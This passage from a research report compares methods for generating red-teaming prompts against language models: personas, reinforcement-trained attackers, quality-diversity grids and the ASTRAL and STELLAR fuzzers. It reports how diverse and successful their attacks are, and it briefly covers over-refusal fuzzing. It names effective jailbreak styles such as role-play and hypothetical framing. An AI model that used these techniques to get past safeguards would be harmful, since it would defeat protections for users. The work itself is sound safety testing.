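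Counting the ideas directly shows the repetition more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The answers also contained 36 other comparisons, most of them rare. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that a labelling model could classify.

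It isn't clear whether people would do better on these tasks, because neither study has a usable set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that most came from language models. "Time is a river" is an old human metaphor, so people might repeat it too.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The models relied heavily on a small set of stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but every model also had a long tail of less common choices. Unguided models can therefore produce unusual outputs, but a tester may have to read many ordinary ones to find them.

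A strong preference like this could easily cause testing to miss one of the medicine assistant's faults. Suppose 80% of an unguided model's prompts included the claim that a doctor had approved more, the rest were divided evenly among the other five framings, and the model had no other preferences. The chance that 100 prompts would include at least one plain question about the next dose of ibuprofen would be 26%, compared with 71% for uniform sampling from the 324 valid combinations.

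Models repeat themselves more in longer runs. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a model wrote five exam questions in response to each of 200 requests, without seeing its earlier questions. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The paper's proposed remedy discards predictable questions, keeps a record of earlier ones and directs the model towards new topics. It eliminated this kind of repetition, but a generator with this much feedback is no longer unguided.

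### Ask for more variety

Asking for originality makes the wording more varied but may not add many ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new versions of their request for a metaphor. The version that told the model to write as a poet known for startling images more than tripled one embedding-based measure of diversity, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a statistically insignificant change.

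The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest versions. However, the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and some of these may have contained new ideas that the count missed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another approach, verbalised sampling, in which the model lists several possible answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws from the list. The model must produce alternatives instead of giving its most likely answer every time.

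*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tested a version of this method on red-teaming prompts for agents that operate computers. The prompts were more diverse than those from separate single requests, and the increase was largest for the most capable models. This result is more relevant than the studies of metaphors and poems because it comes from test prompts, but the paper didn't measure the diversity of the failures those prompts caused.

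The wording of a tester's instructions also affects how often the prompts succeed. Feffer and colleagues generated 22,500 prompts from 45 sets of instructions, keeping the attacking model and method the same. Instructions that named a broad area of harm or one specific harm led to more successes than those that named something in between. Instructions with examples did better than those without, while those that defined the harm did worse. Feffer and colleagues didn't compare how diverse the prompts were, but their results suggest that one set of instructions is a weak basis for judging unguided generation as a whole.

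### Vary the imagined author

Some generators ask a language model to write as a different person each time. This persona is like the speaker in the medicine model, except that it can be anyone the language model can describe.

AutoRed takes descriptions of people from existing collections and has a language model write a harmful request from each person's point of view. Diao and colleagues tested an initial batch on six small models and used the results to train a verifier, which predicts how many of the six a new prompt would defeat. They kept prompts with a predicted score of 5 or 6 and sent low-scoring ones back for rewriting. The final collections contain 6,342 prompts that scored 5 and 820 that scored 6.

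The average difference in meaning between two AutoRed prompts was 0.80 in the larger collection and 0.83 in the smaller one. Five other automated methods, which alter or build on existing prompts, scored between 0.29 and 0.67, so their prompts were much less varied. But Diao and colleagues didn't measure the diversity of the four hand-built sets, or of prompts that the same model wrote without personas. We therefore can't tell from their scores whether AutoRed's prompts are more diverse than people's, or how much of AutoRed's variety comes from the personas.

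Filtering for success can also reduce variety. Among the personas behind AutoRed's most successful prompts, more than half worked in healthcare, construction or manufacturing. The filter also removes most of the output. Diao and colleagues took 50,000 prompts that scored 0 and had two models rewrite them over three rounds. About 4% reached a score of 5 or 6 with one model and about 9% with the other. They also warn that the method needs a writing model with weak safety training, and such models may become harder to find.

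Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, started from RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites existing prompts to fit different types of risk and styles of attack. They added a persona to each rewrite, either an expert red-teamer or an ordinary user. They compared versions that used the same persona throughout with versions in which a language model invented new personas and kept each one if it suited the prompt at least as well as the last.

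Each version produced 2,000 prompts. The diversity score in the table is 1 minus self-BLEU, based on single words, so a higher score means the prompts shared fewer words.

| Persona | Diversity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 0.61 | 11% |
| Political strategist (expert) | 0.49 | 18% |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 0.51 | 28% |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 0.60 | 13% |
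| Yoga instructor (user) | 0.54 | 13% |
| Newly generated experts | 0.62 | 23% |
| Newly generated users | 0.67 | 15% |

All four fixed personas lowered diversity, and the two fixed experts lowered it most. Their prompts probably shared more vocabulary because each set was written in the voice of one character. The historical revisionist's prompts had the highest success rate and the second-lowest diversity. Prompts from newly generated user personas were the most diverse and still succeeded slightly more often than those from RainbowPlus alone.

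New personas add new words, which could raise this score even if the prompts tested the same things. But newly generated users also led on an embedding-based measure that compared how successful prompts differed from similar unsuccessful ones. This suggests that the gain went beyond vocabulary. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so the success rates may depend on that model's particular behavior. Deng and colleagues also caution that the personas can be stereotypes and don't show what real people with those backgrounds would try.

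A comparison with human writing is less favourable to personas. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of human-written prompts with two sets that language models wrote for personas from the PersonaHub collection. The human prompts were more diverse on all five measures, which included repeated phrases, repeated grammatical patterns and similarity in meaning. These were ordinary requests to an assistant, so the gap could differ for red-team prompts.

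In a second experiment, Kambhatla and colleagues asked models to respond to creative writing prompts as different people. Adding detail to the personas barely increased variety. For example, "A PR manager" produced about as much variety as a longer description of the manager's expertise. For the medicine assistant, a brief label for each speaker may therefore work about as well as a detailed biography.

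### Attackers trained to succeed

Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's outputs and makes similar outputs more likely. A developer can train an attacker this way by rewarding every prompt that makes the target fail. If the reward depends only on success, the attacker earns no extra reward for trying a new approach once it has found one that works. An attacker trained against the medicine assistant could claim in every prompt that a doctor approved more, and it would earn nothing extra for finding the ibuprofen fault.

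Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs. The attacker, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours and received a reward for each success. The defender, Phi-4-mini, learned to refuse the successful attacks. Each run had 12 rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

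To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other behaviours and measured the average embedding distance between prompts for the same behaviour. The table compares the trained attacker with its untrained version. Success is the share of behaviours for which the first prompt worked against the original defender.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity compared with the start | 63% | 61% | 63% |
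| Same comparison with prompts of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Near-duplicates before training | 4.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Near-duplicates after training | 21.2% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

Longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, and the prompts grew longer in every run, so length explains some of the fall in diversity. It still fell by about 30% when Tava compared prompts of similar length.

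In two of the three runs, diversity rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level before falling, and it didn't drop below 75% in any run until the tenth update or later. A shorter experiment could have made it look as if training makes attackers more diverse. Tava ended the experiment early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing low diversity in all three runs. Because diversity fluctuated between updates, stopping then may have made the fall look somewhat larger or more certain than it was.

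A narrower set of prompts can still find more failures. Across the three runs, the attackers had 541 successes during the first three updates and 5,616 during the last three. An automatic labeller classed 14% of the early successes and 63% of the later ones as hypothetical framing. Another approach, format transformation, fell from 53% of the successes to 16%, but the number of successes that used it rose from about 290 to about 880. The untrained attacker wrote more varied prompts, but so few worked that it revealed less about the defender.

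Tava's experiment used one pair of fairly small models and didn't include a comparison in which the reward also encouraged variety. It measures variety only within each behaviour, because the attacker received a list of behaviours and couldn't ignore any of them.

Attackers that choose their own topics can miss most of the possible topics. *Active Attacks* (2025) compared several training methods and found that prompts from the earlier methods all fell into a single hazard category, even when the method was meant to encourage variety. The paper's own method, which moves the attacker from easy targets to harder ones, reached six of 11 categories.

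### Keep the best prompt of each kind

Quality-diversity methods borrow the idea of a feature model to prevent this narrowing. The tester divides the possible prompts into a grid with one cell for each combination of features, and a program keeps the best prompt it has found for each cell. A new prompt replaces an old one only if it belongs to the same cell and scores higher, so repeated versions of one successful trick can't displace other kinds of prompt.

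*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* uses 14 categories of risk and 11 styles of attack, which make 154 cells. Its method, QDRT, trains four attackers and gives each one some of the styles. At each step, an attacker receives a category and a style and tries to write a matching prompt. Its reward is the average, over the target's possible replies, of

(probability that the reply is unsafe) × (probability of the requested category) × (probability of the requested style).

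Other language models estimate these probabilities. If all three are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If the prompt is just as effective but has only a 0.1 probability of using the requested style, the reward falls to 0.08. An attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating one successful style for every request.

The table shows the share of the 154 cells that each method filled against three target models. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming also keep a grid, but rewrite existing prompts instead of training an attacker. REINFORCE is a standard form of reinforcement learning. GFlowNets train the attacker to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its reward, so that it doesn't concentrate on the highest-scoring prompts.

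| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark prompts | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Training on examples labelled by cell, without reinforcement | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

QDRT filled nearly every cell. Much of the benefit seems to come from naming the features, because an attacker trained on labelled examples, without any reinforcement learning, did at least as well as GFlowNets. An attacker trained the same way but without the labels filled 60% to 73% of the cells.

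These figures count a cell as filled even if its prompt rarely works. Dividing the prompts' total score for unsafe replies by the number of filled cells gives an average of 0.62 to 0.86 for QDRT and 0.67 to 0.82 for GFlowNets. QDRT's prompts were therefore about as effective as those from GFlowNets, and QDRT led mainly because it filled more cells.

Coverage also doesn't show how evenly an attacker spreads its prompts across the grid. A single prompt fills a cell, so an attacker could write thousands of prompts of one kind and a handful of others and still score well. This may partly explain why REINFORCE filled more than half the grid here but stayed in one hazard category in *Active Attacks*.

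The comparison favours QDRT because the same grid was used to train and score it. The researchers partly addressed this by relabelling the styles with a model not used in training or the main evaluation, and QDRT still had the highest total score on all three targets. But they kept the same list of styles, risk categories and risk labels. A test with a different taxonomy would show whether the extra variety extends beyond the original grid.

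QDRT rewards an attacker for matching the requested features but, unlike a model-based generator, doesn't guarantee a match. Other models then assign each prompt to a cell. If they misclassify a prompt, a cell can look filled when it contains a prompt of another kind.

The grid also has to suit the system under test. QDRT's version puts all medical, financial and legal advice in one category, so the final suite could contain at most 11 prompts from that category. A tester could instead divide questions for the medicine assistant by medicine and framing, which gives 30 cells. The 30-test array from earlier has one test for each medicine and framing pair, but it could easily miss the ibuprofen fault. A quality-diversity search would catch the fault if it tried all three request types in the cell for plain questions about ibuprofen and the judge recognised the bad answer, but this would take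 more than 30 tests.

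## What do direct comparisons on language models show?

In the closest comparison with a hand-built suite, a feature-based generator drew nearly twice as many unsafe replies as the suite did. In later experiments on safety prompts, random choices from a feature model produced fewer failures than a guided search, but the failures were usually more varied. No experiment found for this report also included unguided generation, so the feature model's own contribution remains unmeasured.

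### ASTRAL: cover every combination

ASTRAL, a tool that Ugarte and colleagues released in January 2025, uses a feature model with three factors: 14 categories of harm, six writing styles (such as slang, role-play and misspellings) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). No rule excludes any combination, so there are 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations. ASTRAL requests three prompts for each, or 1,260 in total.

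GPT-3.5 writes the prompts. Besides the chosen category, style and technique, it can receive three kinds of help:

- 20 prompts for each category that had already drawn unsafe replies from GPT-3.5
- three examples of each style and each persuasion technique
- a web search for recent news

Ugarte and colleagues tested three versions of ASTRAL: one with only the successful prompts, one that added the style and persuasion examples, and one that also searched the web. They compared each with 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, 90 drawn at random from each category. Both suites were balanced by category, and ASTRAL's was also balanced by style and persuasion technique.

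The ASTRAL paper tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3 in about November 2024. GPT-3.5 also judged the replies. On five of the seven models, ASTRAL's best version found more than twice as many unsafe replies as BeaverTails. It found 31% more on Vicuna and 22% more on Llama 3. The version without web search found 56 unsafe replies on Llama 3, compared with 59 for BeaverTails.

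Two weak models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, gave 639 of the 1,121 unsafe replies that the version without web search drew in 8,820 tests. All seven models tested are now old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

### How much of the gain came from coverage?

Web search raised total unsafe replies only from 1,121 to 1,126. Unsafe replies rose from 21 to 54 on Llama 2 but fell by 28 across the other six models combined. Ugarte and colleagues suggest that prompts about recent events work better on older models, which were not trained on those events. They ran each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

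The examples of style and persuasion had a larger effect on some models. They raised the number of unsafe replies from 216 to 271 on GPT-3.5 and from 267 to 368 on Mistral, but lowered it slightly on three others. Even without these examples or web search, ASTRAL drew more unsafe replies than BeaverTails on all seven models.

At least three possible explanations remain: ASTRAL used a feature model, it gave GPT-3.5 successful prompts to imitate, and its prompts were new. Every version of ASTRAL had all three advantages. BeaverTails was already public, so developers could have trained their models to refuse its prompts. Prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote without a feature model would also have been new, so they might have beaten BeaverTails too.

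The results by style are the best evidence that the feature model helped. Each style had 210 prompts, so their counts of unsafe replies can be compared directly. Role-play drew the most unsafe replies on four of the seven models without web search and on five with it. Technical language also drew many, though neither style was effective on the Llama models. Most existing datasets contain few prompts in these styles, so including them in the feature model probably led ASTRAL to find failures that BeaverTails missed.

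This doesn't show that covering all 420 combinations was worthwhile. A suite of only role-play prompts might have drawn more unsafe replies with the same budget. The persuasion techniques made little consistent difference, yet including five of them made the suite five times as large. Equal coverage is more useful for finding out which features matter than for getting the most unsafe replies.

Ugarte and colleagues counted unsafe replies but did not measure how many kinds of failure those replies represented. They also did not report how often GPT-3.5's prompts had the requested features. One of their published example prompts is a question about how failings in Maine's child-abuse investigations continue to affect children's safety. A model could answer it helpfully without doing harm, so the prompt is a poor test of whether the model refuses harmful requests.

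The smallest failure counts may also be mostly judging errors. In a validation test, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 2.4% of safe replies. At that rate, it would flag about 30 of 1,260 safe replies, more than the 21 failures counted for Llama 2 without web search. Its error rate on Llama 2 is probably lower, because plain refusals are easy to recognise, but only human review could show how many of the 21 are real failures. In the LEST study, which included human review, Moshood and colleagues confirmed only 19 of 312 flagged failures.

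### STELLAR: search for combinations that fail

STELLAR, which Sorokin and colleagues introduced in January 2026, has a larger feature model than ASTRAL. The version for safety testing has eight features, which cover the category of harm, ASTRAL's styles, persuasion, politeness, slang and disturbances such as missing words or typing errors. Instead of trying every combination, STELLAR uses evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the most promising tests:

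1. It chooses 20 combinations of features at random.
2. A language model, Dolphin 3, writes a prompt for each combination, with five BeaverTails prompts as examples.
3. The system under test replies, and GPT-4o-mini scores each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).
4. The search favours combinations with low scores. It swaps feature values between pairs of them and occasionally changes a value at random.
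5. It removes prompts that are too similar in meaning to others, tests the new ones, and repeats the process until time runs out.

For example, the search might start with a parent's plain question about the next dose of paracetamol and a nurse's question, framed with a doctor's approval, about the largest dose of ibuprofen. Swapping the medicines gives a parent's plain question about the next dose of ibuprofen, which reveals the assistant's ibuprofen fault. But the fault involving a doctor's approval affects 54 combinations, while the ibuprofen fault affects only four. A search that favours failures could easily spend most of its time on the more common fault.

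Sorokin and colleagues compared STELLAR with three other methods. The first chose combinations at random from the same feature model. The second used a covering array to include as many combinations of four feature values as time allowed. The third was ASTRAL, with its own smaller feature model and no web search. In the safety study, each method had two hours per run, and the results are averages over six runs. The researchers also tested two navigation assistants for three hours per run, but left out ASTRAL because it handles only safety prompts.

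The quality of the judge limits what these experiments can show. On 1,000 labelled replies from BeaverTails, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.79. This score combines precision *P*, the share of flagged replies that are really unsafe, with recall *R*, the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If precision and recall were both 0.79, about one in five of the judge's flags would be false, and it would miss about one in five unsafe replies. The F1 score for the navigation replies was 0.71.

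In the safety study, STELLAR's tests exposed failures at a higher rate than any competing method's on all six models. Its failure rate ranged from 27% of tests on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B, and averaged 2.2 times that of the best competing method. In the navigation study, its failure rate was 2.5 times as high on average.

A navigation failure could be minor. The assistant's wording was scored on relevance (weighted 0.55), directness (0.3) and offering a next step (0.15), and any score below 0.75 counted as a failure. A relevant reply that offered a next step but was very wordy would score 0.70 and fail.

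### More failures, but less variety

To compare diversity, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failing prompts from all methods and grouped them by similarity. The table shows the share of these groups that each method reached in the safety study.

| System under test | Random | 4-way coverage | STELLAR | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 96% | 96% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% | 78% |
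| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% | 82% | 58% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 91% | 91% | 86% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 88% | 79% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 89% | 89% | 79% | 56% |

Random sampling and 4-way coverage both reached more groups than STELLAR on four of the six models. STELLAR led on GPT-5-Chat and tied with random sampling on GPT-4o. Sorokin and colleagues argue that its lead on GPT-5-Chat matters most, because failures are harder to find on a strong model.

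These figures don't correct for the number of failures, which favours STELLAR. That advantage could explain its lead of two percentage points on GPT-5-Chat. The results on the other models are more striking because STELLAR reached fewer groups there despite finding more failures.

In a September 2026 follow-up, Sorokin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing equal numbers of failures from each method. They also grouped the failures by both prompt and reply, and tested two versions of STELLAR that rewarded diversity. These versions keep an archive of earlier failures, favour prompts unlike those failures, and regularly replace the least promising tests with new combinations, chosen either at random or for their distance from the archive.

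The next table averages the results for six models in the new safety study, with two hours per run as before.

| Method | Flagged failures per run | Failure groups reached in equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR with diversity reward, random replacements | 115 | 60% |
| STELLAR with diversity reward, distant replacements | 120 | 58% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| 4-way coverage | 83 | 61% |
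| Random | 77 | 65% |

Random sampling found the fewest failures but the most varied ones. Rewarding diversity made STELLAR's failures more varied but cut their number by more than 40%. Even then, the failures were less varied than those from random sampling.

The follow-up doesn't support the idea that search gives more diversity on models that are harder to break. Random sampling found the fewest failures on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gpt-oss-120b, about 21 per run on each. In equal-sized samples, it still reached more of the failure groups than STELLAR did, with 45% against 35% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 54% against 25% on gpt-oss-120b. The safety tables leave out GPT-5-Chat, the only model on which STELLAR had led in January.

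The January figures come closer to measuring how many kinds of failure each method finds in two hours, because they include all the failures from each run. Random sampling did better on most of the models in those figures, though the two studies used different models and grouped the failures differently.

Random sampling didn't have an advantage on every application. On an open-source navigation assistant, random sampling reached 82% of the failure groups, STELLAR 75%, and the version that favoured distant replacements 86%. All the methods reached at least 94% on two of the other three in-car systems. Random sampling and the version that favoured distant replacements both averaged 78% over all five applications.

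Results for 4-way coverage were less consistent. On an open-source assistant that controls a car's windows, lights and heating, 4-way coverage found 57 failures per run, more than twice as many as random sampling. But in samples of equal size, those failures covered only 28% of the groups, compared with 54% for random sampling. Perhaps two hours was only long enough to run the first part of the covering array, and neighbouring tests in an array can be very similar. Sorokin and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

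### Are groups of similar failures really different kinds?

Automatic grouping can split one kind of failure into several groups. In the follow-up study, an expert from BMW reviewed groups of failures from an industrial car-control assistant and recommended merging some of them. Merging them left six types, such as ignoring part of a request or confirming a change that the assistant had not made. A method could therefore reach many more groups without finding a new type of failure.

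The January study compares the methods more directly by type of failure, for BMW's navigation assistant. The researchers grouped the assistant's faulty answers, read samples from each group and identified nine types of failure. STELLAR found between 48% and 91% of the failures in each type, and random sampling and 4-way coverage found the rest, so STELLAR found no type that both other methods missed.

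That includes the two types that the company's earlier testing had not found. In one, a disturbance such as a missing word made the assistant misread the name of a place. In the other, the assistant showed the driver technical instructions. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that STELLAR is especially good at finding such uncommon failures. It found 83% and 60% of the failures of these two types, but the simpler methods found both types too.

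STELLAR's higher failure count is more useful to a developer who wants many examples of each type of failure, perhaps to train a better model, than to a developer who needs only one example of each before starting repairs.

### Random sampling still uses a feature model

In these experiments, "random" means choosing feature values at random and asking a language model to write a matching prompt. The random suites therefore used the same categories, styles and disturbances as STELLAR's suites, so they count as model-based fuzzing. Neither study included unguided generation, such as asking Dolphin 3 for harmful prompts without giving it any features.

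In the safety studies, random sampling and 4-way coverage gave similar results, so a covering array added little to random choice for those prompts. Because both methods sample from a feature model, this comparison doesn't show whether using one helps. The similar results fit the pattern in ordinary software testing, where dividing up the inputs helps only if the divisions reflect where the failures are.

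The comparison between ASTRAL and random sampling comes closer to testing the value of a feature model, because the two methods used feature models of different sizes. In the September safety study, they found similar numbers of failures, but the failures from random sampling were more varied. The extra features in its model, such as politeness, missing words and filler words, may have helped.

Other explanations are possible. ASTRAL and STELLAR give the writing model different examples, and the researchers did not test ASTRAL's method with STELLAR's features or the reverse. Missing words and filler words also change a prompt's embedding, so some of the extra groups could reflect surface differences rather than different faults in the system under test.

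### What a reduced suite misses

The only way to tell how many failures a reduced suite misses is to run the full set of combinations. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for models that answer questions about images. The questions have known answers, so the experiment avoids some of the difficulty of judging harmful replies, though it is not red-teaming.

The researchers altered 1,500 pairs of images and questions. They used five kinds of image change, such as blur, and five kinds of text change, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every pair therefore had (5 × 4) × (5 × 4) = 400 combinations of an image change and a text change. They tested all of these on four models, along with the original pairs and the individual changes, and collected about 2.6 million replies.

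The researchers then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and after every individual change. For two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the tests of combined changes failed, so the average failure rate hid how many questions were affected. About 90% of the failures occurred again when the researchers repeated the tests.

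A covering array for this problem has four factors: the two kinds of change and their two strengths. Twenty-five tests are enough to include every pair of values. Wan and Wang averaged the results of 64 such arrays and compared them with other ways of choosing 25 tests for each question. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
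|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of values | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from three other models | 80% | 80% |

Pair coverage beat random choice but missed more than 40% of the affected questions. Many failures depended on a particular combination of all four factors, and 25 tests can cover only 25 of the 400 combinations. Testing the strongest changes first did better than the best of the 64 arrays.

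The learned order worked best because models often failed under the same combinations. Learning it required complete results from the other models, which took at least 327,000 calls in Wan and Wang's setup. This is more practical for a developer who has already tested earlier models. For example, a developer who had run all 324 combinations on one version of the medicine assistant could start testing the next version with the combinations that had made the earlier one fail.

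*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung and a fourth colleague, 2026) instead presents a system that tries to predict the results of tests it doesn't run. Three kinds of change, each at six strengths including zero, give 216 combinations. TestifAI tests the 91 that involve no more than two changes at once and trains a simple statistical model on the results. The model then predicts how accurate the tested system would be under the other 125.

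If the changes acted independently, a system that is correct 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes would be correct 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. The statistical model can learn departures from this multiplication rule if they appear in tests that combine two changes.

On four image tasks and one language task, the error in predicted average accuracy was generally below seven percentage points. It reached about 11 points in one group of tests where all three changes were severe. Arif and colleagues warn that predictions may fail if an effect appears only when three or more changes are combined, and suggest adding a few tests of such combinations. In the language task, a small model classified pairs of questions by whether they meant the same thing, which is very different from red-teaming a modern assistant.

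Predicting an average also doesn't identify which inputs fail. The medicine assistant's ibuprofen fault affects four of 324 combinations, or 1.2%. A prediction could miss all four and still be off by well under seven percentage points. TestifAI may help a tester estimate overall reliability or choose where to test next, but a red team still has to run a test before it can report a failure.

### Which comparisons are missing?

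A direct comparison would test a formal generator, a hand-built suite and unguided generation on the same systems with equal budgets. We found no such experiment. The table lists the closest evidence for each part of the comparison.

| Comparison | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Feature model and hand-built suite | ASTRAL and BeaverTails, with 1,260 prompts each | Kinds of failure, repeated runs and a suite written for the system under test |
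| Feature model and unguided generation | None found | The whole comparison |
| Hand-built suite and unguided generation | Studies of ordinary requests written by people and by models with personas | Red-team prompts, a version without personas and the failures they cause |
| Fixed templates and prompts written by a language model | None found | The whole comparison, with the same feature choices for both |
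| Different ways to sample a feature model | STELLAR and its follow-up | Failures confirmed by people |

Some related studies measure diversity but compare other methods. *ORFuzz* (2025) describes a mutation-based fuzzer that looks for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The paper reports the refusal rate, the similarity between prompts and the number of safety categories they cover. Choosing carefully among mutations was important for diversity. However, the fuzzer alters existing prompts, so the study doesn't test generation from a formal description.

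Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, select each test from an existing collection of inputs by comparing candidates with the inputs already tested and taking earlier results into account. Their method found failures with fewer tests and produced more varied outputs. A tester could use it to improve any of the three kinds of suite, but the paper doesn't show which kind is best to start with.

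ASTRAL and STELLAR don't use templates, so they guarantee only the features they request, not the text of the prompt. Fixed templates would give a stronger guarantee, but without a comparison, we can't tell whether they would reveal more or fewer kinds of failure.

An experiment like ASTRAL's could fairly easily add the missing test of unguided generation. The same language model could write another 1,260 prompts from the same pool of successful examples, but without an assigned category, style or persuasion technique. Another version could assign only the category. Comparing the three versions would show how much each part of the feature model contributed. Each new version would need 8,820 replies from seven models.

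Writing a new suite of 1,260 prompts by hand would take 105 hours at five minutes per prompt. A smaller comparison, with 100 prompts from each source, would take about eight hours of writing, plus time to build the feature model and review the replies. It might miss rare failures, but it would include the unguided prompts and newly written human prompts that existing experiments lack.
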